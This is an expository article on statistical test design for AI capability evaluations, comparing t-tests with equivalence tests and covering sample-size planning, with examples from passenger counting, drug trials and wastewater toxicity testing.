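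The extra condition does limit false clearance, because the noisiest studies can no longer pass. For studies in which each participant takes both drugs, Schuirmann calculated that the highest risk was 6% with 12 participants, 9.6% with 42 and 11.9% with 102, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. Many users of the method wrongly thought the risk in studies of ordinary size was 5%, because they ran the t-test at that level. Others wrongly thought it was 20%, because they required 80% power.

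The power approach also shares the t-test's fault of rejecting acceptably small differences when the data are precise. Suppose the limits are again 20 units and the standard error is 2.5, with 40 degrees of freedom. Two identical drugs pass 95% of the time, but drugs that differ by 12 units, well within the limits, almost never pass. TOST would pass them more than 90% of the time.

The power approach sometimes passes more acceptable drugs than TOST at α = 5%, but only because it also runs a higher risk of passing unacceptable ones. Schuirmann found that if researchers accept that higher risk, they can set α for TOST to match, and TOST is then at least as likely to pass a drug at every acceptable difference. So evaluators have no reason to prefer the power approach to an equivalence test, though it does improve on a t-test with no power requirement.

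### How good passenger counters came to fail

The relation between the two tests came to matter in practice in German public transport, where a passenger counter's systematic error must not exceed 1%. Siebert and Ellenberger give the example of two Berlin operators that each take in about a billion euros a year. If one counted 1% too few passengers and the other 1% too many, and the counts determined the split of only a tenth of the shared revenue, about two million euros a year would go to the wrong company.

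To approve a counter, inspectors compare its counts with careful manual counts and calculate the average error. Under the old industry rule, they used a t-test and approved the counter if the average error was not significantly different from zero. The rule set the manufacturer's risk of having a perfect counter rejected at 5% to 10%, but left the user's risk of getting a biased counter at 50%.

The rule drew attention for the opposite mistake, when counters that seemed to work well began to fail. In February 2015 Siebert and Ellenberger constructed an extreme case with three measurements, in which the counter was off by one passenger once and by two passengers twice. At least 1,000 passengers boarded, so the total error was at most half a percent. But the three errors are so similar that their average, 1.67 passengers, is five standard errors from zero, and the counter fails. It would have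 passed with the same average error if the individual errors had varied more.

The association of German transport companies, which publishes the rule, responded in June 2015 by allowing an equivalence test as an exception for counters with very consistent errors, but under conditions so strict that existing counters could not benefit. Nobody yet clearly understood how the two tests were related, and contracts across the industry specified the t-test. So Siebert and Ellenberger first tried to repair the t-test with as few changes as possible.

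### Repairing the t-test

Their revised t-test uses the sample-size formula a second time, after the data are in. For a single average error, and with a counter that may err in either direction, the formula is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\beta} + z_{1-\alpha/2})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Before the inspection, the planners choose α and β, guess σ, and calculate n. Afterwards they know the observed standard deviation, s, which will differ from the guess. They cannot change n any more, and they do not want to change β, because in a t-test it is the user's risk. That leaves α. They put s in place of σ and solve for the value of α that makes the formula true again, which Siebert and Ellenberger write as $\hat\alpha$:

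$$z_{1-\hat\alpha/2} = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{s} - z_{1-\beta}$$

They then run the t-test at this new level, so the counter passes if its average error is at most $z_{1-\hat\alpha/2} \times s/\sqrt{n}$ in either direction.

The same repair works in the AI example, where the test is one-sided and the planned false-clearance rate was 20%. Suppose the standard deviation turns out to be 30, so that the standard error is 8.0. The new z value is 10/8.0 − 0.842, or about 0.41, which gives an α of 34%. The cutoff is 0.41 × 8.0, or 3.3 points, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary t-test. False clearance stays at 20% instead of rising to 65%, but the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 34%. The evaluators have too few runs to keep both rates at their planned levels, and keeping false clearance low is more important.

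Siebert and Ellenberger found two defects in this method. One appears when the sample is so small relative to s that $\Delta\sqrt{n}/s$ is less than $z_{1-\beta}$. The z value is then negative, which in a two-sided test would require a significance level above 100%. The equation has a usable solution only if n is at least $z_{1-\beta}^2\,s^2/\Delta^2$.

The example uses a limit of 1%, α = 5% and β = 2.5%. Each measurement covers one door at one stop, and its error is expressed as a fraction of the average number of people boarding. Planners who expect a standard deviation of 0.05 will take 385 measurements. If the observed standard deviation is 0.15, the revised t-test needs at least 864 measurements to give any answer, and a correct plan would have required 3,458. The ordinary t-test gives an answer with 385, but it passes any counter with a measured error of up to 1.5%, so a counter whose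 true error is exactly 1% has a 74% chance of approval.

The other defect appears when the counter is much more consistent than the planners expected. The z value is then large and $\hat\alpha$ is tiny, so a computer that calculates z from 1 − $\hat\alpha$/2 is working with a number extremely close to 1. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, and once the planned standard deviation is about 2.62 times the observed one, the computer rounds that number to exactly 1. This makes z and the cutoff infinite, so every counter passes, however biased it is, and the inspectors get no error message. An overestimate of that size is plausible when technology is improving.

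### The repaired t-test is an equivalence test

Both defects come from calculating $\hat\alpha$, and it turns out that nobody needs to. Put the expression for the z value into the cutoff:

$$\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{s} - z_{1-\beta}\right)\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \Delta - z_{1-\beta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The right-hand side is the cutoff of an equivalence test with margin Δ and the t-test's β in place of α. Siebert and Ellenberger call this the t-test-induced equivalence test. They reach the same result by a longer route, writing both cutoffs in terms of the ratio of observed to planned standard deviation. They also show that the sample-size formulas of the two tests become identical if α and β are swapped.

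The formula for the cutoff uses only subtraction, multiplication and division, and its z value is fixed in advance, so the rounding problem no longer arises. With 385 measurements and a standard deviation of 0.15, the cutoff is 1% − 1.5% = −0.5%. The size of an average error can't be negative, so every counter fails. This is the right result, because the data are too few to show that the error is under 1%.

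This lets evaluators convert an existing t-test plan to an equivalence test without changing the number of runs. The plan for 28 runs per model, with α = 5% and β = 20%, becomes an equivalence test with a 20% limit on false clearance and a planned false alarm rate of 5%. If the standard deviation is 15 as expected, both tests have a cutoff of 6.6 points and clear the same models. They disagree only when the standard deviation is not 15. The conversion also shows how lenient the original plan was, since a 5% limit on false clearance would have lowered the cutoff to 3.4 points.

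When people say that this method bounds the type II error, they mean the t-test's type II error, which is false clearance. The algebra does not limit false alarms, which are the equivalence test's type II errors.

### What the change cost

One of the large transport companies behind the original rule commissioned a separate expert report, which confirmed the findings. In July 2018 the association replaced the t-test with an equivalence test. The new rule limits the user's risk to 5%, with 2.5% in each direction.

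Ellenberger and Siebert (2021) report in *Introducing the Partitioned Equivalence Test* that the change made samples up to four times larger. Lowering the user's risk from 50% to 2.5% raises its z value from 0 to 1.96, so the squared sum in the sample size formula rises from 1.96² to (1.96 + 1.96)², which is four times as large. Costs also quadrupled, because most of the money pays people to count passengers by hand.

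Ellenberger and Siebert then looked for savings that would leave the user's risk unchanged. In their partitioned test, a person or an algorithm sorts video recordings of passengers getting on and off into those the counter probably got right and those it may have got wrong. People check all the doubtful recordings but only a random sample of the rest, and the inspectors combine both sets of results into one confidence interval. A poor sorter widens the interval and wastes effort, but it does not make approval of a biased counter more likely, because the random sample reveals the errors the sorter missed. Ellenberger and Siebert estimate savings of about 20% when people do the sorting and 50% when an algorithm does. AI evaluators who pay experts to grade long transcripts could use the same design, with a cheap automated grader as the sorter.

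The association, VDV, has since revised its recommendation again to cover comparison counts from video. But the old reasoning is still used elsewhere. Baden-Württemberg's *Anforderungskatalog „Automatische Fahrgastzählung“* (2025), the German state's list of requirements for passenger counters, includes a test for systematic error that a counter passes if the 95% confidence interval for its error includes zero. This is the t-test rule, so a noisier comparison makes it easier to pass. The state also caps the measured error at 2% for most vehicles, which rules out the worst cases. But the cap makes no allowance for chance, so a counter whose true error is exactly 2% will meet it about half the time. Operators may use the association's method instead, but they do not have to.

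## What does an underestimated standard deviation cost an equivalence test?

When scores vary more than planned, an equivalence test still limits false clearance to 5%, but the evaluators fail to clear more harmless models, because the cutoff of 10 − 1.645 × SE falls as the standard error grows. For a model whose true gain is zero,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha} - \frac{\Delta}{SE}\right)$$

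The right-hand side is the same as in the formula for the t-test's false-clearance rate, so the percentages are the same, but here they are the risk of holding back a harmless model. The table again assumes 28 runs per model.

| True standard deviation | False clearance at a true gain of 10, one-sided test | False alarm at a true gain of zero, one-sided test | False alarm at a true gain of zero, TOST |
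|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15 (as planned) | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 22.5 | 5% | 49% | 98.6% |
| 30 | 5% | 65% | practically 100% |
| 45 | 5% | 79% | practically 100% |

The one-sided test therefore has 80% power if the planned standard deviation is correct, but 35% if the true one is twice as large. A small, harmless gain lowers the power further. If a model's true gain is 5 points, the chance of a false alarm is 65% even at the planned standard deviation, and 85% at a standard deviation of 30.

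*A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions* (Tang, 2018) gives a power formula that accounts for σ being estimated. With that formula, the one-sided test's false alarm rates rise by at most about one percentage point.

### Why TOST does worse

With TOST, a model can also fail by scoring too low. At the planned standard deviation, a model with no gain has a 20% chance of a measured gain above 3.4 points and a 20% chance of one below −3.4, so it passes 60% of the time. At a standard deviation of 22.5, the measured gain has to fall between −0.1 and 0.1 for the model to pass, and the power is 1.4%. At about 22.7, the two cutoffs meet and no result can pass.

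Boulaguiem, Quartier and colleagues (2023) note in *Finite sample corrections for average equivalence testing* that researchers can end up in this position by planning the sample with too low a standard deviation from an earlier experiment. But the limit applies to the standard deviation *estimated* from the data, so a model still has a small chance of passing when the true one is too large. In the example, TOST can pass a model only if the estimate is below about 22.4. When the true value is 22.5, the estimate is that low in about half of all evaluations, and the overall chance of passing is about 5% instead of 1.4%. When the true value is 30, the estimate is that low in about three evaluations in a thousand. The measured gain must then also be very close to zero, so a model with no gain passes about once in 8,000 evaluations.

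When only a gain is dangerous, evaluators should use the one-sided test. If the new model is 5 points worse than the reference and σ is 15 as planned, the model passes the one-sided test 98% of the time but passes TOST only 33% of the time. For 80% power when the two models perform equally, TOST needs 39 runs per model, while the one-sided test needs 28.

### Attempts to recover the lost power

Sometimes a difference in either direction matters, as when testing whether a compressed language model still behaves like the original. For these cases, statisticians have looked for tests with more power than TOST on noisy data. Such tests can gain power because TOST is stricter than it needs to be. In the example, with a standard deviation of 22.5 and a true gain of 10 points, TOST wrongly declares equivalence only 0.4% of the time, when 5% is permitted.

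Anderson and Hauck's test, the lenient one that Schuirmann criticised, uses this slack but exceeds the nominal type I error rate. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) report in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem* that, in the few cases Anderson and Hauck calculated, the actual rate may be between 5.7% and 6.1% instead of the nominal 5%.

Brown and colleagues constructed a test that uses the slack without exceeding a 5% error rate. On a graph with the measured difference on the horizontal axis and the observed noise on the vertical axis, the results that pass TOST form a triangle. Its base runs from −Δ to +Δ, and its tip marks the largest noise at which any result can pass. We can draw semicircles of different sizes around the corner at +Δ. If the true difference is exactly Δ, σ affects which semicircle a result lands on but not where along it. A test that passes exactly 5% of the results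 on every semicircle therefore has a 5% error rate at every σ.

On small semicircles, the triangle already covers 5%. Larger ones extend past its far side, so it covers less of them, and Brown and colleagues add an area above the triangle to make up the difference. When the standard error is 0.55 times the margin, their test has almost twice TOST's power to declare two identical treatments equivalent. In the AI example, this would correspond to a standard deviation of about 21. TOST's power there is 14%, so even doubling that power would leave the test failing about three times in four. The improvement is negligible when the standard error is below 0.4 times the margin, as it was meant to be in the 28-run plan.

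The added area has no upper edge, so the test will declare equivalence however large the measured difference is, if the data are noisy enough. Brown and colleagues looked for a fundamental argument against this but did not find one, and Munk had shown that any test without this feature loses all its power when the variance is large. Brown and colleagues concede, though, that a statistician might be embarrassed to declare a difference smaller than the margin while estimating it to be larger, and they offer two trimmed versions of the test. One rejects every measured difference outside the margin. The other removes the upper part of the area, so that any result that passes would also pass with less noise.

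Boulaguiem and colleagues propose a simpler correction, the α-TOST. They run TOST at a higher significance level, α\*, chosen so that the actual error rate at the margin rises to 5%. They tried it on 17 pairs of pig skin samples, each treated with an antifungal cream and its generic version. On a logarithmic scale, the margin was 0.223, the measured difference 0.023 and the standard error 0.134. That standard error was too large for TOST to declare the creams equivalent at any measured difference. The correction gave an α\* of 7.48% and an interval from −0.166 to 0.211, which lies within the margin.

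The 5% rate is exact only if the standard error is known. When it had to be estimated, the highest error rate across 10,000 simulated settings was 5.3%. Ordinary TOST, which cannot exceed 5% in theory, reached nearly the same rate, so most of the excess is probably simulation noise. The α-TOST also keeps the link to a confidence interval, unlike Anderson and Hauck's test and Brown and colleagues' test. In *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, Berger and Hsu (1996) warn against assuming that every 5% equivalence test corresponds to a 90% interval.

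None of this makes a badly underpowered evaluation informative. If σ were known, the α-TOST would pass a model with no gain 19% of the time at a standard deviation of 22.5, 11% at 30 and 7% at 45. It would pass a model with a gain of exactly 10 points 5% of the time in each case. At a standard deviation of 45, a pass is therefore almost no help in telling which of the two models the evaluators have. Schuirmann's objection to inadequate studies seems right here, even though the error rate stays within its limit.

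The one-sided test needs such repairs less, because a harmless model always has more than a 5% chance of passing it. At those three standard deviations, a model with no gain passes 51%, 35% and 21% of the time.

### What evaluators know about a model they could not clear

Evaluators can fail to clear a model because it is dangerous or because the data are too imprecise, and the confidence interval helps show which. Suppose the standard error is 4.0 points, as planned. If the measured gain is 18 points, the 90% interval runs from 11.4 to 24.6, which is good evidence of a dangerous gain. If the measured gain is 5 points, the interval runs from −1.6 to 11.6, which is compatible with both no gain and a dangerous one. If the standard deviation is actually 30, the interval for a model that scored exactly the same as the reference runs from −13.2 to 13.2, so the evaluators cannot clear even that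 model.

Evaluators should report the last two results as inconclusive. They can then collect more data under rules fixed in advance, try to make the scores less noisy, or rely on other evidence. Meanwhile, someone has to decide how to treat the model.

American regulators have a test for toxic wastewater that treats an inconclusive result as a bad one. Laboratories keep small organisms in the wastewater and compare them with a control group in clean water. The older method of analysis presumes that the wastewater is harmless, but the Test of Significant Toxicity, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 2010, presumes that it is toxic. According to an EPA training course (EPA, 2024), a laboratory testing for long-term effects has to show that the organisms' response, such as their number of offspring, is more than 75% of the control group's. If it cannot, it declares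 the sample toxic.

EPA aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%, but as in the AI example, the actual rate depends on the noise. The California State Water Board's *Evaluating Laboratory Performance with the Chronic Ceriodaphnia dubia Reproduction Toxicity Test* (2019) compares laboratories that count the offspring of water fleas. It measures noise by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Of six laboratories with data from 2012 to 2015, four were precise enough to keep false alarms at 5% with ten replicates per group. A fifth needed more than ten, and the sixth, with a typical coefficient of 0.23, would have had a higher rate even with twenty.

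### Should an uncleared model count as dangerous?

The main reason to treat the model as dangerous until better evidence arrives is that a false alarm is easier to undo than a false clearance. This default, which resembles Anthropic's policy on the CB-1 threshold, also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who is usually best placed to reduce that uncertainty.

The main objection is that the default penalises developers for noise. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk*, a conference paper on wastewater plants, argues that the reversed test presumes every sample is toxic and so produces more false permit failures, particularly when the organisms vary a lot. An AI developer with a harmless model would face the same problem if results on the tasks were erratic. The developer would have to delay the release or restrict the model, and pay for more runs, much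 as switching to an equivalence test made passenger counting more expensive.

After several false alarms, a manager will also be tempted to overrule a real one. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, with a gain of 10 points, and the others have no gain. At the planned standard deviation, 35% of the models that evaluators fail to clear are dangerous. At twice that standard deviation, only 14% are, which is close to the 10% among all new models, so the developer learns little when a model isn't cleared.

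How much weight to give false clearances and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that establishing equivalence is a decision, not purely an inference, and that weighing the losses can lead to seriously different results from a significance test. In the AI example with a standard deviation of 30, evaluators could raise the limit on false clearance from 5% to 20%, which would cut the false alarm rate from 65% to 34%. If one model in ten is dangerous, the looser limit is better only when a false clearance does less than about 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio is surely higher for help with a biological weapon, but it may not be for other capabilities if the damage from misuse would be easy to repair.

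There are also options between clearing a model and imposing every restriction. Under California's draft rules, a plant must fail two water tests in a calendar month before the failures count as a violation. Two violations in the same month or in consecutive months oblige the plant to investigate and reduce the toxicity. An AI developer could similarly respond to one inconclusive evaluation with temporary safeguards and further runs, but it should not publish the weights until those runs are done.

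### Who gains from more runs

If the developer pays for the evaluation, the choice of test affects how many runs the developer will want. The table shows the chance of clearance at a standard deviation of 15.

| True gain | Test | 8 runs per model | 28 runs | 112 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t-test | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | Equivalence test | 38% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | t-test | 87% | 74% | 36% |
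| 4 | Equivalence test | 20% | 44% | 91% |
| 10 | t-test | 62% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | Equivalence test | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With a t-test, more runs never raise the developer's chance of clearance, even if the model is completely harmless. A developer with a dangerous model can triple its chance by cutting the runs from 28 to 8. Fitzgerald, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, makes the same criticism of researchers who use ordinary significance tests to show that an effect is absent.

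With an equivalence test, a developer whose model is dangerous does not benefit from doing fewer runs. A developer whose model is harmless has less incentive to pay for more runs the closer the true gain is to the margin. If the true gain were 9 points, an 80% chance of clearance would require about 2,800 runs per model, and the developer may prefer to argue for a wider margin instead.

EPA says it reversed the test partly to give laboratories an incentive to produce precise data, and there is some evidence that they respond. At a laboratory of the Los Angeles County Sanitation District, the typical coefficient of variation fell from 0.17 before 2012 to 0.10 in 2012–2015. The State Water Board credits the new test, but the yearly figures show that most of the fall came before May 2014, when permits in the region began to require it. By 2018 the typical coefficient had risen to about 0.14.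 The laboratory's noisiest tests became less extreme after 2014, and it now runs 20 replicates per group, which reduces its risk of a false alarm to less than 1%. Because 10 would be enough to keep that risk at 5%, the extra replicates are probably the clearest sign that the incentive works.

The board also compared the two methods on 209 tests from before the change. The older method failed three samples with a measured effect of at most 10% and passed five with an effect of at least 25%. The reversed test did neither. Its rule makes passes at 25% or more impossible, but the absence of failures at 10% or less shows that these laboratories were precise enough to avoid them. Between 10% and 25%, the reversed test failed 13 samples, compared with five under the older method.

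With an equivalence test, a developer may also be tempted to repeat the whole evaluation until the model passes. A model with a 10-point gain has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. The developer could also reduce the noise by dropping tasks with erratic results, including tasks where the model occasionally shows a dangerous ability. EPA tells permit holders to consider all valid data from a test and to choose the statistical method before testing begins. An AI evaluator could adopt both rules, and combine the runs from repeated evaluations instead of letting the developer pick the best evaluation.

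## How many runs should be planned when the standard deviation is unknown?

Evaluators who do not know the standard deviation can estimate it from a pilot, a small first batch of runs, before deciding how many runs the main evaluation needs. If they use a t-test, planning enough runs is their only protection against false clearance, whereas in an equivalence test the planned number of runs affects only the rate of false alarms.

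### Using the pilot estimate as it stands

The simplest method is to put the pilot's standard deviation, s, into the sample-size formula in place of σ. If the evaluators run one of the models 10 times in the pilot, s will be below σ about 56% of the time. The estimated variance, s², is right on average because less frequent but larger overestimates balance the underestimates.

Across all possible pilots, the main test's power averages about 75% instead of the planned 80%. On average, a t-test therefore falsely clears a model with a gain of 10 points about 25% of the time. An equivalence test raises a false alarm at the same rate for a model with no gain. Power varies widely between pilots, and nearly one in five leaves it below 60%.

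Even so, a small pilot is much better than a guess. If σ is twice as large, the pilot estimate will usually be about twice as large, and the evaluators will plan about four times as many runs. Their average power is about 75% whether σ is 15 or 150, while the fixed plan of 28 runs had only 35% power when σ was 30. Dantzig's theorem does not rule this out, because the number of runs now depends on the pilot results instead of being fixed in advance.

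### Planning on an upper limit

To guard against a pilot that happens to be too steady, evaluators can plan on a value that σ probably does not exceed. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes this method, which the statistician Richard Browne proposed in 1995. If the pilot estimate has k degrees of freedom (one less than the number of runs, if they all come from one model), the upper limit for the variance at confidence level X is

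$$s_{U}^2 = \frac{k}{\chi^2_{1-X,\,k}}\; s^2$$

where $\chi^2_{1-X,\,k}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls below with probability 1 − X. Browne recommended X = 80%. With 10 pilot runs, k is 9, the chi-squared value is 5.38 and the variance is multiplied by 9/5.38 = 1.67. The required number of runs grows in the same proportion, and the standard deviation is multiplied by 1.29.

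| Pilot runs of one model | Chance that the estimate is too low | 80% limit: multiply the standard deviation by | Multiply the runs by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 1.56 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 56% | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 54% | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 53% | 1.14 | 1.29 |

If scores are normally distributed, four out of five pilots now lead to a main test with at least the intended power. After a 10-run pilot, the average power is about 88%. Higher power means fewer false clearances with a t-test and fewer false alarms with an equivalence test.

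Planning with the 80% limit will make most evaluations larger than they need to be. *Estimating the sample size* and *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* are both about medical trials. The second, a simulation study, found that the 80% limit makes 80% of the planned trials too large, by up to 50% when the pilot is small. *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff*, a trial protocol for training HIV counsellors, is more cautious and plans to use a 90% limit, which after a 10-run pilot would multiply the number of runs by 2.16.

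A larger pilot can reduce the total number of runs. If the estimated standard deviation is 30 points, planning with its 80% upper confidence limit leads to 187 runs per model after a 10-run pilot and 155 after a 20-run pilot. Ten more pilot runs would therefore save 64 runs across the two models in the main evaluation.

Julious and Owen used the noncentral t distribution to derive a smaller correction, designed to give 80% power on average over all possible pilots. After 10 pilot runs, it multiplies the number of runs by about 1.19. That seems enough for a developer who does many evaluations and cares about the overall rate of false alarms. An evaluator who relies on a t-test to judge one model has more reason to use the upper limit.

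### Stein's two-stage procedure

Charles Stein's 1945 procedure guarantees the intended power whatever the value of σ, and the pilot runs count towards the final result. For two models with the same standard deviation, it works as follows.

1. Run each model $n_0$ times and calculate $s_0$, the standard deviation estimated from both models' scores. It has ν = 2$n_0$ − 2 degrees of freedom.
2. Calculate the total number of runs per model,

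$$N = \max\left\{n_0,\ \left\lceil \frac{2\,(t_{1-\alpha} + t_{1-\beta})^2\, s_0^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil\right\}$$

   where the t values come from Student's distribution with ν degrees of freedom and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

3. Run each model another N − $n_0$ times.
4. Calculate the measured gain D from all N runs per model, but calculate its standard error, $s_0\sqrt{2/N}$, with the standard deviation from the first stage only.

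The evaluators can then run either test with ν degrees of freedom. They flag the model under the t-test if D is more than $t_{1-\alpha}$ standard errors above zero, and clear it under the equivalence test if D is more than $t_{1-\alpha}$ standard errors below Δ.

The formula for N is the usual one with $s_0$ in place of σ and t values in place of z values. With 10 first-stage runs per model, the t values are 1.734 and 0.862, and the square of their sum is 6.74, compared with 6.18 for the z values. The guarantee therefore requires only about 9% more runs than if σ were known. The evaluators need 31 runs per model if $s_0$ is 15 and 122 if it is 30.

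To see why this works, note that the mean of a normal sample is independent of its standard deviation. The evaluators choose N by looking only at $s_0$, so their choice does not favour high or low gains. Whatever $s_0$ was, D still follows a bell curve around the true gain θ with a standard deviation of σ√(2/N). It follows that

$$\frac{D - \theta}{s_0\sqrt{2/N}}$$

has exactly Student's t distribution, although N itself is random.

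If the true gain is Δ, D divided by its standard error is the sum of this t-distributed quantity and $\Delta/(s_0\sqrt{2/N})$. The rule for N makes the second term at least $t_{1-\alpha} + t_{1-\beta}$. The t-test misses the gain only if the sum is below $t_{1-\alpha}$, which requires the t-distributed quantity to be below $-t_{1-\beta}$. This happens with probability β, so the false-clearance rate is at most β for every σ.

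Another way to see it is to look at the t-test's cutoff, which rises with the noise when the number of runs is fixed. Under Stein's procedure the evaluators add runs until it is back at about 6.7 points, whatever $s_0$ was. (If the first stage alone is more than enough, the cutoff is lower and the power is above the target.)

A t-test can therefore be made safe with enough runs. An equivalence test on the same runs limits false clearance to 5% and false alarms for a model with no gain to 20%. But the second limit corresponds to 80% power, which is an average over possible first stages. If the first-stage results happened to vary unusually little, the power will be lower, and the evaluators can't know this when they choose N.

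Stein's guarantee can require any number of runs, because N grows with the square of $s_0$. A standard deviation of 300 would require about 12,000 runs per model, although the 0–100 scale in the example limits the number to about 375. Suppose the evaluators can do at most 60 runs per model and σ is 30. With a t-test, the false-clearance rate is 43%. With an equivalence test, it is still 5%, but having too few runs leads to a false-alarm rate of 43%. Evaluators who can do only a limited number of runs should therefore use the equivalence test even with a two-stage plan.

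If the models' scores may vary by different amounts, each model needs its own number of runs. *Te Test* (2022) describes Chapman's version of the procedure, which makes each model's total number of runs proportional to the variance of its first-stage scores. If the new model's standard deviation is 30 and the reference model's is 15, the new model gets about four times as many runs. *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (2017) describes an extension by Dudewicz and Dalal for finding the highest mean among several groups. An evaluator could use it to find the most capable of several versions of a model and concentrate on that one.

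### Re-estimating the number of runs midway

Stein's final test estimates the standard deviation from the first stage only, which seems wasteful when that stage has 10 runs and the second has 112. Many medical researchers instead use an internal pilot, in which they estimate the standard deviation partway through the trial, adjust the sample size, and then do an ordinary test on all the data. Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistics and Uncertainty Adjustments in Efficient Adaptive Design*, trace the idea to Wittes and Brittain in 1990. The power is approximately as planned, but the test's error rate may no longer be exactly 5%, because the number of runs depends on data that are also used in the final test.

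For equivalence tests, the error moves in the dangerous direction. Glimm, Yau and Woehling (2019), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing*, studied trials in which the researchers who adjust the sample size do not know which participants got which treatment. Those researchers can calculate only a total variance, treating all participants as one group. If the treatments' effects differ, the difference adds to this variance. In the AI example, with σ = 15 and a true gain of 10 points, the total variance would average about 250 instead of 225.

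A low total variance is therefore a sign that the measured difference happens to be small. When the total variance is low, the researchers stop early, while the data support equivalence. When it is high, they add participants, which dilutes the unfavourable early result. This raises the rate of false clearance.

Glimm and colleagues simulated a case with 15 participants per group in the first stage, a margin of one standard deviation and no limit on the size of the second stage. The false-clearance rate was 5.83% against a nominal 5%. In 2.3% of the simulations, the total variance was so low that no more participants were needed, and 46% of those simulations wrongly ruled out a difference as large as the margin. Across all their simulations with an unlimited second stage, the highest false-clearance rate fell from 6.26% with 10 participants per group in the first stage to 5.45% with 30 and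 5.18% with 80.

A larger first stage does not always reduce the error rate. Glimm and colleagues also calculated the one-sided error rate for an all-or-nothing rule, under which researchers stop if the total variance is below a threshold and otherwise add so many participants that the first stage hardly affects the result. With a margin of half a standard deviation, the error rate rose slightly as the first stage grew, from 6.0% with 12 participants per group to 6.2% with 40.

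They recommend at least 15 participants per group in the first stage and a final total between two and three times the first stage. These rules kept the error within 5.3% in their simulations. But the maximum can leave a study with too few runs if the original guess of the standard deviation was far too low. Evaluators who stopped after 28 runs per model and found a standard deviation of 30 would need 112 runs per model, four times the first stage. The maximum would limit them to 84, which would give 70% power.

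An increase from 5% to 6% is small compared with the t-test's increase from 20% to 65% in the example, and it is avoidable. AI evaluators can calculate the variance within each model's scores, as Stein did, instead of the total variance, and a program can report the within-model variance without revealing the means. If they also calculate the standard error as he did, the 5% limit is exact for normally distributed scores.

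Some of the other repairs do not suit an equivalence test. *Some Notes on Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation* (2013) calculates a separate t statistic for each stage and combines the two, using cutoffs from a million simulated pairs of t values. The method relies on the t statistic being independent of the total variance, which is true when the null hypothesis is zero difference but not when it is a difference of 10 points.

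Bartroff and Lai object that two-stage designs choose the second-stage sample size without allowing for uncertainty in the first-stage estimates. They add a third stage, so that researchers can adjust the sample size again, and calculate new cutoffs to keep the type I error at its intended level. *Efficient three-stage t-tests* presents a related method that assumes σ lies between two known bounds, or equivalently that researchers have set a minimum and a maximum sample size. This seems closer to how evaluators work, since they usually know their budget.

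Adding runs because of the measured gain is riskier than adding them because of the noise. Bartroff and Lai mention a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks in bypass patients. The benefit at an interim analysis was half what had been expected, which led to a proposal to enlarge the trial. An ordinary test is no longer valid in such cases, though statisticians have devised adjusted tests for them. If evaluators do an equivalence test after 28 runs per model and, when the test doesn't clear the model, add another 28 per model and test again, a model with a gain of 10 points has about an 8% chance of being cleared instead of 5%.

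### How many times to train a model

Machine-learning researchers face the same planning problem when they claim that a new training method works as well as an old one. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes how to plan equivalence tests of such claims. Each run in the paper trains a model again from a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The paper's formula can also be used for capability evaluations, but its numbers don't apply there because a run is usually another attempt by a model that has already been trained.

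The statistical model has two sources of variance. Retraining changes how good the trained model really is, with variance σ², and a finite set of test items adds measurement noise, with average variance $\bar v$. If every run gets fresh test items, a run's measured score has variance σ² + $\bar v$. A larger test set reduces only $\bar v$, so once the test set is big, making the comparison more precise requires more training runs.

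For a true difference of zero, a margin δ and a target power π, the number of runs per method is

$$n \ge \frac{2\,(\sigma^2 + \bar v)\,\left(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

This is the familiar formula, except that $z_{(1+\pi)/2}$ replaces $z_{\pi}$ because Knopov and Shvai use TOST, which tests both directions. With few runs, they use t values instead of z values.

Researchers usually score all runs on the same test items. The formula should then omit $\bar v$, because the variance between runs, s², already includes the item noise that matters for that test set. On one language task, including $\bar v$ would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20. The resulting comparison applies only to that test set, and more runs cannot show whether it would hold on another.

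Knopov and Shvai checked the formula in 270 simulated settings, each repeated 2,000 times. The settings combined three levels of variation between runs, six run counts (from 2 to 20), three levels of performance and five true differences. With at least five runs per method and a predicted power of at least 20%, the predicted power was always within 2.5 percentage points of the simulated power. When the true difference was exactly at the margin, the rate of false equivalence stayed close to 5%. The highest of 108 such rates was 6.3%, about what chance would produce. The formula is unreliable with fewer than five runs per method, and they advise doing at least five.

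The work grew out of a comparison Knopov had published with two runs per method. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that an image classifier scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a familiar one. The two methods averaged 0.702 and 0.708. The difference of 0.006 was within the margin of 0.01, but its 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. In a simulation with the observed variance and no true difference, the test showed equivalence about 3% of the time with two runs per method. For 80% power, the formula gives 12 runs per method.

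The figure of 12 runs is uncertain because it relies on a variance estimated from only four runs. A rough 95% interval for the required number extends from 4 into the thousands. The figure also assumes that the true difference is zero. If the true difference equals the measured one, 12 runs give 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42.

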